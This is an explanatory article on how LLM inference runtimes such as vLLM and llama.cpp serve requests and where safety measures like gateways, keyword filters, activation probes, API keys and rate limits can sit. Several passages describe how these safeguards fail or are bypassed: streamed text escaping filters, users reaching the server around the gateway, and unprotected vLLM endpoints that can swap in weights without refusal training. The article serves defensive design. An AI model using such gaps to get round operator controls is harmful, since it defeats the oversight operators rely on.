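# Inference-Serving Frameworks such as vLLM and llama.cpp, and the Safety Measures They Allow

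## What a serving runtime does with a request

A serving runtime is the software that loads a large language model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and uses them to answer requests. Whether the model runs in a data centre or on a laptop, a runtime has to read the weights into memory, turn the user's text into numbers, carry out the calculation and turn the result back into text. The best-known open-source runtimes include vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama.

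Runtimes bear on AI safety because many safeguards lie outside the model. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, so the refusals go wherever the weights go. But someone has to build a filter that blocks certain prompts, a limit on how much one customer may ask, or a log of who asked what into the runtime, or place it in front. How much these safeguards can do depends partly on the runtime's design and partly on its operator, the person or organisation that runs it.

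### Four runtimes

vLLM came out of the Sky Computing Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Its purpose is to serve many users at once from costly hardware, and its creators built it around PagedAttention, a method for managing the memory that each conversation takes up. The PyTorch Foundation, the open-source body that hosts the project, lists chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Intel and Amazon among those it runs on. In January 2026 several of the creators founded a company, Inferact, to commercialise vLLM, with $150 million of seed funding at a valuation of $800 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026). The founders, Mo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Inferact Launched*, gave their aim as making inference (the running of a trained model) cheaper and faster.

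Inferact does not formally control vLLM. vLLM's *Governance Process* gives the right to approve code changes to individuals, not companies, but three of the five lead maintainers it names, Woosuk Kwon, Simon Mo and Kaichao You, are also founders of Inferact. Engineers from Red Hat, NVIDIA, AMD and other firms also contribute, and sign many of the 2026 articles in vLLM's *All Posts*. The governance document puts speed first among the project's design values. The others are ease of use, wide coverage of models and hardware, reliability in production and ease of extension. None of these values concerns what a model may tell its users, which is in effect left to the operator.

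SGLang is a close rival of vLLM that also began as academic research and targets the same data-centre processors. Temkin (2026), in *Inference startup Inferact lands $150M to commercialize vLLM*, reported that the startup RadixArk, which unnamed sources said was valued at $400 million, now commercialises SGLang.

llama.cpp started at the other end of the hardware range. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023 with the goal of running a model on a MacBook by means of 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in about four bits where sixteen are usual. His original notes described it as "hacked in an evening", as Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalled. The title of Willison's post gives the project's present home: Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face, the company behind the main public site for sharing models, in February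 2026. The team announced version 1.0.0 on 13 November. By then, according to Bevenius (2026), in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*, the software ran on anything from consumer machines to high-end enterprise servers.

Ollama, which dates from 2023 and is maintained by a company of the same name, is for people who would rather not configure any of this. It downloads a model and starts a local server for it, typically on a desktop or laptop. It relies on llama.cpp for much of the underlying work. *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026) lists Ollama, LM Studio and Jan as local tools that run on the llama.cpp engine.

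### From the user's message to the last token

Suppose a customer types "What is the capital of France?" into the chat window on a company's website. The account below follows the request through vLLM. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces the code step by step as it stood in August 2025. Details have changed since then and differ between runtimes, but all runtimes share the main stages.

In a large deployment, the message first reaches a gateway, a separate program in front of the runtime that checks, limits, routes or logs requests. Small deployments often have no gateway. vLLM's *Introducing Kinference* (November 2026) presents one such gateway, still in alpha, as a control layer for groups of vLLM servers. Kinference accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. It can classify them (for personal data, among other things), enforce a limit for each customer and choose which vLLM server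 should answer.

The next part of the runtime is the API server, which receives requests over the network and returns answers. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs.) A chat request arrives as a list of messages, each labeled with a role that shows whether it is an instruction from the application's developer, a question from the user, or an earlier answer from the model. Many chat APIs keep no memory between turns, so the application resends the whole conversation each time.

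The model reads its input as one continuous sequence, so the runtime uses a chat template to convert the list of messages into that sequence, with special markers where each message begins and ends. A developer trains a chat model on one particular template and normally publishes that template with the weights. If the runtime applies a different one, the model still produces text, but it may confuse who said what. These errors are hard to trace. In a remark that Willison (2026) quoted in March, Gerganov described "a long chain of components" between the typed task and the result, and said the chain was fragile and its parts were developed by different parties. He was explaining why local models so often work badly with coding agents, but a safety measure that depends on the same chain is exposed to the same problems.

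The API server then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. vLLM adds an identifier, the arrival time and the settings for choosing output tokens, then passes the request to an engine, the part of the runtime that schedules requests and runs the model on the hardware. If there are several engines, vLLM picks the one with the lowest score, calculated as four times the number of waiting requests plus the number of running ones. For example, an engine with two requests waiting and ten running scores 18, so vLLM would instead choose one with none waiting and sixteen running, which scores 16.

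The engine and the API server can run on different machines. In Gordic's example, two machines with eight GPUs each run four engines between them, and only one of the machines runs an API server. A program running alongside the API server can read every prompt as text without having access to the calculation, which takes place in the memory of processors elsewhere.

The engine keeps requests in a queue, and its scheduler takes them in order of arrival or priority. When a request's turn comes, the engine begins prefill, in which it runs the model over the whole prompt. Each token passes through the model's layers, and each layer computes a new set of numbers for it, called activations. Within each layer, an attention mechanism relates each token to the ones before it, using two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. The engine stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't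 have to recompute them while generating the answer.

From the activations at the last position the model computes its logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler turns these scores into a choice. In the usual method it first converts them into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more predictable when it is low and more varied when it is high. The sampler then draws a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, often after discarding unlikely candidates.

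The order of these operations matters. By default, the llama.cpp build that Debian packages discards tokens first and applies the temperature last. In a toy vocabulary where "Paris", "The" and "It" have logits of 5, 4 and 2, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. One default rule keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 95 per cent, which removes "It". The default temperature of 0.8 then sharpens the remaining probabilities to about 78 per cent for "Paris" and 22 for "The". That last shift comes from the settings, not the model's weights. The operator chooses those settings, or the customer does, since many runtimes let each request carry its own.

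Once the first token is chosen, prefill ends and decode begins. In each decode pass, the engine runs the model on only the newest token, reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens from the cache, computes new logits and samples the next token. In the simplest case, a 300-token answer takes one prefill and 299 decode passes. Prefill usually keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy, while decode spends most of its time fetching weights and cached values from memory to produce one token per request in each pass.

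After each pass, vLLM turns the new token back into text and checks whether to stop. It stops when the answer reaches its length limit or the model produces a special end token. A request may also list stop strings. If one of them appears in the output, vLLM cuts the answer off just before it and aborts the request. Application developers use stop strings to keep answers tidy, but they also show that the runtime can already end an answer because of what it contains.

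Most chat products stream, which means that the API server sends each piece of text as soon as the engine generates it. The customer reads "The capital of" while the engine is still generating "France". Without streaming, the API server collects the whole answer and returns it once, together with the reason it ended and a token count. Streaming a short answer makes little difference to the customer's comfort, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to check the answer first, because text already on the customer's screen cannot be taken back.

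### Who operates the runtime

The path is much the same everywhere, but the operator is not, and four arrangements cover most cases.

A developer may serve its model only through its own API, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their strongest models. The developer then runs the gateway and the engine itself, or has another company run them under its terms, and customers never receive the weights.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it, so a third party can host the model and sell access. Requests then don't pass through the model's developer. vLLM is common among these hosts. According to vLLM (2024), eight of the ten official partners for real-time use of Meta's Llama 3.1 served it with vLLM. *Investing in Inferact*, from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), claims more broadly that nearly all the leading inference services use vLLM, but the firm co-led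 Inferact's funding round and has an interest in the claim.

An organisation can also run an open-weight model for its own staff, on hardware it owns or rents. The abstract of *Open Source Agentic Inference*, a Red Hat engineer's talk at QCon AI (2026), gives three reasons for doing so, which are cost, control over data and less dependence on a provider. All three matter more with coding agents, because one developer's task can trigger dozens of model calls. In this case, the organisation is the operator and its employees are the users.

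On a personal device, the operator and the user are the same person. This is usually the case with Ollama and often with llama.cpp, although llama.cpp's server can also handle requests from several users at once.

### Control points and three questions

A control point is a place on a request's path where a safety measure can read, delay, change or stop it. The gateway is a natural place for a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The scheduler, which handles token IDs, can hold a request back or drop it. During prefill and decode, a probe, which is a small classifier, can read the model's activations. After the model computes the logits and before the sampler picks a token, a measure can rule out particular tokens.

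To judge a measure at any of these points, it helps to ask what information it can access, whether it can act before the text reaches the user, and who can switch it off. A keyword filter is a simple example. Suppose an operator sets its gateway to reject any request containing a word from a forbidden list, which includes "sarin", the name of a nerve agent.

The filter receives the messages as the customer's program sent them, normally including the earlier turns of the conversation. It does not receive anything the chat template adds afterwards, and it has no access to activations or logits. It matches strings of letters without interpreting them, so it refuses a student who mentions sarin when asking about the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, but passes a request that describes a nerve agent without naming it.

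The filter checks the prompt before the engine has done any work. Answers are harder to filter if the gateway streams them, because "sar" may arrive in one piece and "in" in the next, and the customer will have seen the first half before the filter finds a match. Holding back L − 1 characters, where L is the length of the longest forbidden word, is enough to keep every forbidden word from reaching the customer, even in part. For "sarin" that means four characters, a delay nobody would notice. But if three paragraphs of instructions come before the word, the customer will already have read them. An operator who wants to judge the whole answer before the customer sees any of it has to give up streaming.

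Whoever runs the gateway can switch off the keyword filter. On a developer's own API, this is the developer, and customers have no say. A third-party host decides for itself, and the developer of an open-weight model can at most write conditions into the licence. In an organisation, the administrators decide, but an employee whose computer can reach the API server directly can bypass the gateway and its filter. A personal device usually has no gateway. Gordic's example of a complete request is typed into a terminal and sent directly to a runtime on the same machine. A user who wanted a keyword filter there would have to install it and could remove it at any time.

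## Batching and memory management

Running a single request alone, like the question about France, wastes most of the processor's capacity, so operators of busy servers run many requests through the model together, as a batch. The size of the batch depends mainly on memory, and much of the code in a modern engine is designed to fit more requests into it. That code also determines what a safety measure inside the engine can read and how much the measure slows down other users' requests.

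### Why a single user leaves the processor idle

OPT-13B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2022, has 13 billion weights and takes up 26 GB at two bytes per weight. Suppose it runs on a GPU that can read 1.5 trillion bytes a second from its memory and carry out 300 trillion operations a second, close to what NVIDIA's A100 can do.

To produce one token for one user, the engine has to read all 26 GB of weights, which takes about 17 milliseconds. It also does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 26 billion operations, which takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The user therefore gets at most 58 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Faster memory or smaller weights would help this user, but faster arithmetic would not.

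Prefill largely avoids this problem because the engine applies each weight it fetches to every token of the prompt. Batching brings the same saving to decode. If the newest tokens of two users go through the model together, the engine reads the weights only once, and the second token adds almost no time. On the figures above, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights once the batch reaches 200 requests. Gordic explains more generally that as the batch grows, the time per pass hardly changes until a saturation point, then increases in proportion to batch size. This simple model leaves out the KV cache, the keys and values that the engine must also store and read separately for each request.

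### How much memory a conversation takes

For a model of OPT-13B's type, the KV cache needs

bytes per token = 2 × L × h × b,

where L is the number of layers, h is the hidden size (how many numbers represent a token inside the model) and b is the number of bytes per number. The 2 counts the key and the value. OPT-13B has 40 layers and a hidden size of 5,120, so one token takes 2 × 40 × 5,120 × 2 = 819,200 bytes, or about 0.82 MB. A conversation of 2,048 tokens, the longest that the model can handle, takes about 1.7 GB.

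*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced vLLM, describes serving this model on an A100 with 40 GB of memory, of which 12 GB remained for the cache after the weights and some working space. The length of an answer is not known in advance, so earlier systems reserved one contiguous block of memory large enough for the maximum length. Each reservation takes 1.7 GB, so only 7 requests fit, far below the 200 needed to keep the arithmetic units busy. If each conversation ends after 300 tokens, 85 per cent of the reserved space is never used. Reservations of different sizes also leave gaps between them that are too small for another request. In the earlier systems that Kwon and colleagues profiled, only 20.4 to 38.2 per cent of the cache memory held the keys and values of actual tokens.

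Many current models need less memory per token because they use grouped-query attention. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. In the older design, each head computes its own queries (the numbers it compares with the keys of earlier tokens), keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. The hidden size in the formula then gives way to the number of key-value heads, n, times the size of each head, d:

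bytes per token = 2 × L × n × d × b.

If every eight query heads in a model of OPT-13B's dimensions shared one set of keys and values, each token would take about 0.1 MB, an eighth of the original figure. But conversations have grown more than eightfold, and a million tokens would still take 102 GB, more than an A100's memory.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters, accepts up to a million tokens. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), most of the model's layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size state. In each of those layers, the state takes up about as much memory as the cache for a few thousand tokens. The remaining layers keep an ordinary cache, so vLLM has to manage both kinds of memory.

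Memory still limits throughput on recent hardware. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared two generations of NVIDIA systems on the same 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model. The newer system has 1.5 times the memory per GPU and reached up to 2.83 times the throughput, which SemiAnalysis attributed to the larger batches that the extra memory allows. Shrinking the weights also frees memory for the key-value cache. When vLLM (2026) served DeepSeek-V3.2 with eight-bit weights, the cache often filled and requests had to queue. With four-bit weights, the same requests used only about a quarter of the available cache space.

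### PagedAttention

Kwon and colleagues took their solution from operating systems, which have long divided memory into small pages and allocated them on demand. Their method, PagedAttention, divides the KV cache into blocks of equal size, each with room for 16 tokens by default. For each request, vLLM keeps a block table that lists the location of each block in GPU memory, in order. The blocks can be anywhere in that memory because the attention code looks up their locations in the table.

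The paper's example uses blocks of four tokens. A prompt of seven tokens fills one block and three places of a second, which vLLM happens to put in physical blocks 7 and 1. The first decode pass adds its keys and values to the free place in block 1. Both blocks are then full, so for the next pass vLLM takes block 3 from the pool and adds it to the table. When the request ends, vLLM returns all three blocks to the pool. A request wastes at most part of its last block.

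With 16-token blocks, a 300-token conversation with OPT-13B takes 19 blocks, or 0.25 GB, so about 48 such conversations fit into the 12 GB that held 7 before. With 7 requests, each pass reads 26 GB of weights and 1.7 GB of cached values, and the server produces about 380 tokens a second. With 48, each pass reads about 38 GB and takes 25 milliseconds, but throughput rises to about 1,900 tokens a second. Each user's rate falls from about 54 tokens a second to 39, which is still faster than most people read.

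Kwon and colleagues reported that vLLM achieved two to four times the throughput of the best earlier systems at the same latency (the delay a user experiences). One of those systems, Orca, was not publicly available, so they compared vLLM with their own reconstruction of it. On a set of shared ChatGPT conversations, vLLM sustained 1.7 to 2.7 times as many requests per second as even a version of Orca that was given the length of every answer in advance, which no real server could have. The advantage shrank where memory was plentiful and conversations were short.

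Because PagedAttention has to look up scattered blocks, its attention step ran 20 to 26 per cent slower than a highly optimised rival's in the original tests, although the larger batches more than made up for it. Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues objected in *vAttention* that PagedAttention forces programmers to rewrite every attention routine to follow the block table. Their alternative keeps each request's cache in one continuous range of addresses, and lower-level system software supplies physical memory as needed. They measured token generation up to 1.97 times as fast as vLLM's at the time. The two designs implement paging differently, but both allocate cache memory only when a request needs it.

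### Deciding what goes into each pass

The simplest way to batch is to collect some requests, run them until every answer is complete and then start the next group. If the answers in a group of four are 10, 20, 30 and 300 tokens long, the model runs 300 passes with four places in each, and only 360 of those 1,200 places produce a token. New requests have to wait until the longest answer is finished.

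Continuous batching, which Orca applied to language models before vLLM existed, updates the batch after every forward pass. As soon as a request finishes, the engine frees its memory and a waiting request can take its place. vLLM joins the tokens of all requests in the batch into one long sequence so that requests of different lengths can run together. Each token keeps its position within its own request, and an attention mask prevents it from attending to tokens from other requests.

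If the engine processed a very long prompt in a single pass, every other user's answer would stall until it finished. With chunked prefill, the scheduler sets a token budget for each pass, serves the requests that are already decoding first, and uses the rest of the budget for prompts. With a budget of 512 and 12 requests decoding, 500 tokens are left, so a prompt of 1,200 tokens is processed in pieces of 500, 500 and 200. The engine samples the first token of the answer only after the last piece. According to vLLM's guide to V1, the rewritten engine it introduced in January 2025, chunked prefill is on by default wherever possible.

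Because vLLM allocates memory on demand, it can run out in the middle of an answer. The 12 GB in the OPT-13B example hold 915 blocks. Suppose 50 requests have each reached 288 tokens, which fill exactly 18 blocks. Together they occupy 900 blocks, leaving 15 free, but each request needs another block in the next pass. The scheduler then preempts some requests, taking back all their blocks and returning them to the queue. The original design preempts the latest arrivals first. Preempting two frees 36 blocks, which, with the 15 already free, are enough for the other 48 requests to continue.

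The first version of vLLM could copy the evicted values to the computer's main memory and bring them back later. The current engine discards them and recomputes them when the request resumes. Recomputing them is faster than the original generation because the engine still has the tokens it generated, so it can treat them as part of the prompt and process them together in prefill instead of one pass at a time. The user sees a pause in the output while the request is preempted.

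### Prefix caching

Blocks also let the engine reuse work between requests. A company's chat service may begin every prompt with the same thousand tokens of instructions, and each new turn of a chat resends all the earlier messages. With prefix caching, the engine computes the keys and values for a shared beginning once, and later requests use the same blocks.

vLLM recognises a shared beginning by calculating a hash, a short number used as a fingerprint, for each full block. Each hash is calculated from the tokens in the block and the hash of the block before it, so a match on the tenth block means that all ten match. The earlier blocks must be included because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. If the company changes the first word of its instructions, all the hashes change and the engine has to compute all the keys and values again.

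When a new request arrives, vLLM looks up its hashes from the beginning and stops at the first one it does not find. Instructions of 1,000 tokens contain 62 full blocks, so vLLM can reuse 992 tokens and run prefill only on the last 8 and the user's message. A counter on each block records how many requests are using it. When the counter falls to zero, the block returns to the free pool, but its contents remain reusable until the engine needs the space. A later customer's request may therefore run faster because of values cached for an earlier customer, so response times could leak information about the earlier request.

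vLLM's tests for its V1 announcement showed that prefix caching reduced throughput by less than 1 per cent even when no requests matched a cached prefix, and improved performance several times over when many did. The developers therefore turned it on by default. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls the method "almost a free lunch" and names OpenAI and Anthropic among the providers that use it on their public services.

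Reuse is harder with models like Kimi K3, whose fixed-size state changes with every token. The engine can resume only from a point where it saved a copy of the state, and saving one at every token would soon exhaust the memory. vLLM saves copies at the ends of prompts and, if the operator chooses, at regular intervals such as every 32,000 tokens. It can also save a copy when the same prompt beginning appears a second time, since the repeat shows that requests share it.

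### Speculative decoding

Like batching, speculative decoding uses idle arithmetic units, but it does so to serve one person faster rather than to serve more people. A method that takes little compute, often a small draft model, proposes the next few tokens. The main model then processes all of them in a single pass, as if they were part of a prompt, and computes its own prediction at each position. Checking seven proposed tokens takes little longer than generating one, because the engine reads the weights only once either way.

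The engine checks the proposed tokens from left to right, comparing the main model's probability for each token, p, with the draft's, q. If p is at least as large as q, the engine accepts the token. Otherwise, it accepts the token with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the main model gives a higher probability than the draft does, weighting each by its own p − q. If the engine accepts every proposal, the same pass also yields one more token.

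This rule leaves the main model's probabilities unchanged. In the earlier example, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 78 per cent and "The" 22 per cent after the settings were applied. Suppose the draft model gives them 90 and 10 per cent. It proposes "Paris" 90 per cent of the time, and the engine accepts that proposal with probability 0.78/0.90, so it outputs "Paris" 78 per cent of the time overall. The engine rejects "Paris" the other 12 per cent of the time and outputs "The" instead. The draft model proposes "The" itself 10 per cent of the time, which brings the total for "The" to 22 per cent.

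The speed-up depends on how often the draft model predicts tokens correctly. For Kimi K3, Inferact trained a draft model that proposes seven tokens at once. In single-user tests on 16 GPUs, it raised the speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The engine accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass on coding, which is fairly predictable, and about 2.6 on creative writing. On a server whose batches already keep the arithmetic units busy, however, rejected proposals take up capacity that other requests could have used.

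### CUDA graphs

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, and the CPU has to launch each one. At small batch sizes, launching the kernels can take longer than running them. vLLM's developers found this with DeepSeek-V3.2, where each layer required dozens of kernels that finished within microseconds.

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations. The engine records the sequence at startup and later replays it as a unit instead of launching the operations one by one. The recording fixes the sizes of the inputs and their locations in memory, so the engine makes separate recordings for a range of batch sizes and pads smaller batches to fit. If it has recordings for 8 and 16 requests, a batch of 11 runs as 16, with five dummy requests. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, the engine picks the smallest recording that fits each batch. If none fits, it uses eager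 execution, in which the CPU launches every operation separately.

Decode suits this method well because each request normally adds one token per pass. Prefill is harder because the number of requests and their lengths vary, and some attention code needs setup on the CPU. By default, vLLM uses one recording for an entire decode pass and several shorter ones for passes that include prefill, with attention running between them.

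SGLang follows a similar plan for prefill. Its developers mark the functions that cannot be recorded, and the engine stops recording before each one and resumes after it. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) reports prefill speeds for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, handling one request at a time. These interrupted recordings ran 1.70 times as fast as eager execution, and a single unbroken recording, which is still experimental, ran 1.93 times as fast. The gain comes entirely from the launches saved, so it would be smaller when computation takes up most of the time.

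### A throughput result from 2026

In August 2026, vLLM (2026) reported 25,000 tokens a second per GPU for Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 397 billion parameters. The engineers used NVIDIA's GB200 system and four-bit weights. They ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs, so that long prompts could not delay answers already being generated, and transferred the KV cache from the prefill GPUs to the decode GPUs.

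The headline throughput figure counts both input and output tokens. Prompts were about 8,192 tokens long and answers about 1,024, so only about a ninth of the total, or 2,800 tokens a second per GPU, was output. The engineers raised the number of simultaneous requests to 5,120, stopping because the decode GPUs were running out of room for the KV cache. Prefix caching was off because the test used random text with no repetition. A service whose customers share long instructions could get higher throughput by caching them. The vLLM project has since announced that NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin hardware reached 7.8 times the throughput of the GB200 system.

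### How llama.cpp differs

A laptop with one user has no concurrent requests to batch, so memory bandwidth is the main limit on performance. llama.cpp addresses this mainly by making the weights smaller.

llama.cpp reads models from GGUF files. A GGUF file begins with a short header and a list of named properties, including the model's architecture, the tokenizer's vocabulary and usually the chat template. A table then gives the name, shape, number format and position of each array of weights, and the weights follow. One download therefore contains everything needed to run the model. However, whoever prepared the file chose the template, and llama.cpp has to parse a complicated file that may come from a stranger, so flaws in the parsing code matter for security.

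Each array in a GGUF file can have its own quantization format. One of the simplest, Q4_0, groups weights into blocks of 32, stores each weight in four bits and adds one 16-bit scaling factor per block, for an average of (32 × 4 + 16) / 32 = 4.5 bits per weight. Q8_0 does the same with eight bits, for an average of 8.5. Newer formats such as Q4_K use larger blocks with finer scaling inside them, and common mixtures like Q4_K_M use more bits for the arrays most sensitive to rounding. The rounding can also affect how the model behaves.

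Quantizing a 13-billion-parameter model to 4.5 bits per weight shrinks it from 26 GB to 7.3 GB. On a laptop that reads 100 GB a second from memory, this raises the maximum generation speed from about 4 tokens a second to about 14. Users of local models therefore gain speed from quantization even if the larger version would fit in memory.

llama.cpp normally memory-maps the file. The operating system treats the file on disk as if it were already in memory and loads each part when the program first touches it. Starting up is quick, and two programs that use the same file can share one copy. If memory runs short, however, the system may drop parts of the model and read them from disk again, and an ordinary model touches nearly all its weights for every token. The manual page from Debian lists one option that turns mapping off and another that locks the model in memory.

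The program runs on the CPU, on a GPU, or on both, with some layers on each. If half of the 7.3 GB fits on a graphics card that reads 400 GB a second and the rest stays in the laptop's main memory, a pass takes about 9 milliseconds on the card and 37 on the CPU, which gives about 22 tokens a second. This is faster than using the CPU alone, but the card is idle for most of each pass while the CPU processes its layers.

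llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation* describes how the server handles several users at once through slots, each of which processes one sequence at a time. The server uses continuous batching by default. In the option list that Mintlify hosts, the operator sets a total context size, and the example divides 16,384 tokens among four slots, or 4,096 each. This division gives the cache some of the rigidity of the systems that PagedAttention replaced, since a 300-token conversation leaves most of its slot empty, though that hardly matters with four users. One person running a llama.cpp-based setup on a single desktop machine reported in *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, that one coding agent was workable but several long requests at once made speed erratic. The division of labour between llama.cpp and vLLM is also becoming less strict, as vLLM now has a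 version for Apple's chips, aimed at serving several requests at once.

### Shared batches and a fixed fast path

A shared engine stores different users' data in the same memory and processes it in the same pass. Block tables, position numbers and attention masks keep the data separate, and errors in this bookkeeping can make answers badly wrong. During the Qwen3.5 work, two timing errors in the transfer of cache blocks reduced the model's accuracy to zero when the engineers switched on a faster scheduling method. An error that occasionally mixed two customers' data would be much harder to spot than a failure of that size. For Kimi K3, vLLM overwrites unused parts of transferred blocks with zeros so that data from earlier requests cannot leak through them.

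Requests in a batch also share the delay from a safety check. If a check holds up the next pass for 5 milliseconds, the 48 requests to OPT-13B, where a pass takes 25 milliseconds, all lose about a sixth of their speed, even if only one needs checking. The slowdown is greater for smaller models on faster chips. According to vLLM's V1 announcement, the GPU works for as little as 5 milliseconds per pass when running an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. At that speed, the same check would halve the throughput. A check that runs alongside the engine avoids this delay, but the engine may have generated several more tokens by the time the check finishes.

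A safety measure that uses GPU memory leaves less for the KV cache. vLLM measures the free memory at startup and divides it into a fixed pool of blocks. If the operator of the A100 ran a one-billion-parameter guard model on the same GPU, the guard model's weights alone would take 2 GB, and the number of 300-token conversations that fit would fall from 48 to 40.

With prefix caching, a probe that runs during prefill receives activations only for the new tokens, because the engine does not run the model on tokens it finds in the cache. To cover the cached tokens, the operator can save the probe's earlier results or make the engine recompute the whole prompt. vLLM already ignores the prefix cache and recomputes the whole prompt when a customer requests the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens.

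CUDA graphs replay recorded GPU operations without running ordinary Python, so a few lines of Python that inspect a layer's activations have no effect during replay. To run such a probe, the operator has to build its arithmetic into the recording, place it at a break between two recordings, or turn recording off and accept slower inference. SGLang's breaks make it easier to place a probe between recordings during prefill, but a decode pass usually runs from one recording without a break.

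The sampling step has become less flexible too. vLLM's first engine let users supply custom code to adjust the logits of a single request. The current engine accepts only code that the operator loads at startup. This mostly helps operators who want to enforce a rule on every answer, because customers can no longer send their own code with a request.

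## Caller identity, rate limits and usage logs

Every request in a shared batch takes memory and time from the others, so the operator of a shared server has a practical reason to know who is calling. Knowing this also matters for safety, because an operator who cannot tell callers apart cannot cut off the one misusing the model.

Authentication establishes who is calling, usually through an API key, a long secret string that the caller's program sends with each request. Authorisation determines what that caller may do, and a quota limits how much they may use. People often treat these as one thing because a single key can serve for all three, but one can fail while the others still work. Suppose a university runs an open-weight model for its students. Ana's key identifies her, allows her to chat with the model but not change it, and entitles her to a million tokens a day. If she accidentally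 publishes the key, anyone who copies it can authenticate as her, and the damage stays small only if the university also enforces the permissions and the quota.

### What the runtimes check

vLLM has an option to require an API key, and an operator who turns it on might assume that the server is now closed to everyone else. vLLM's *Security* advises against relying on it. The server checks the key only for addresses whose path begins with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere, which include the standard chat functions. An endpoint (an address on the server that performs a particular function) outside those paths, meant for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, gives access to the same model without a key. Other unprotected endpoints can pause the server, abort requests in progress or update the model's weights. Updating the weights is the most serious for safety, since the new ones need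 not include the developer's refusal training.

Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication*, written for its packaged version of vLLM, calls the key "basic protection". Its table shows three endpoints that require the key and two health checks that don't, but omits the other open endpoints that vLLM lists.

Where vLLM checks the API key, it does not check what each caller is allowed to do. For example, an operator can let callers load LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves, while the server is running. The endpoint for loading them is under /v1 with the chat endpoints and accepts the same key, so anyone with the key could use it. The feature is off by default, and the vLLM project advises operators who need it to restrict it to trusted administrators by other means.

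llama.cpp's server answers everyone unless the operator sets a key. By default it also listens only on 127.0.0.1, an address that other machines can't reach, which makes the missing key fairly harmless on a laptop. Trouble starts when someone changes the address to share the model with colleagues and forgets the key, one of the ways in which servers end up open to the whole internet. The August 2026 manual page from Debian shows that the operator can set several keys, for example one per user, but it lists no permissions, rate limits or quotas to go with them. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* advises against using the server on untrusted networks at all and leaves rate limits and access controls to the operator. The project does not even count bugs that let a caller overload the server as vulnerabilities.

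With either runtime, the operator has to add the missing checks in a gateway. vLLM recommends using a reverse proxy that forwards requests only to endpoints on an approved list, and suggests adding further authentication, rate limits and logging there too. The university's gateway can look up Ana's key, confirm that students may use the endpoint and deduct the tokens she uses from her allowance. The university also has to configure its firewall so that only the gateway can connect to the API server. If the gateway forwards every request under a single key of its own, only the gateway's logs can show which student sent each one.

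### Why a count of requests is a poor limit

Suppose the university allows each student 60 requests a minute. Ana asks a short question, with 200 tokens of prompt and 100 of answer. Ben sends 28,000 tokens of court judgments and asks for 16 alternative summaries of 2,000 tokens each. The chat API lets him set the number of parallel completions, so he can do this in one request. Ana's request uses 300 tokens and Ben's uses 60,000 (28,000 + 16 × 2,000), 200 times as many. On a model that needs about 0.1 MB of cache per token, hers takes up 31 MB and his takes up 6.1 GB, about half of what Kwon and colleagues had left for the cache on their A100. Ben's request would take up even more if the summaries didn't share one cached copy of the prompt.

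The table compares three limits the university might set for each student, assuming steady use, 40 tokens a second for each answer and negligible prefill time.

| Limit per student | Ana's requests per minute | Ben's requests per minute | Ben's tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 requests a minute | 60 | 60 | 3,600,000 |
| 120,000 tokens a minute | 400 | 2 | 120,000 |
| 4 requests at a time | 96 | about 5 | about 290,000 |

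The token limit measures the work most closely, but the length of an answer isn't known when the request arrives. The gateway can reserve the maximum that the request permits and return the unused tokens afterwards, or it can admit the request and deduct the tokens later, which lets a student exceed the limit. To allow short bursts, many gateways keep a balance for each caller that grows at a steady rate r up to a ceiling C, and admit a request only if the balance covers it. Over t seconds a caller can then use at most C + r × t tokens. With a ceiling of 120,000 tokens and a rate of 2,000 a second, Ben can send two 60,000-token requests at once and then one every 30 seconds.

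Tokens also differ in how much compute they take, which a plain total doesn't reflect. The engine can process Ben's prompt in a few large passes, while each 2,000-token summary needs about 2,000 decode passes. A prompt already in the prefix cache needs almost no compute.

A limit on simultaneous requests accounts for long answers, because each request counts against the limit until it finishes. But it doesn't account for memory. Unless the gateway counts each parallel completion as a separate request, the limit could admit four of Ben's requests at once, which would need about 25 GB of cache, twice what the A100 had free. The slots in llama.cpp's server also limit simultaneous requests, but all users share them, so one user can fill them all.

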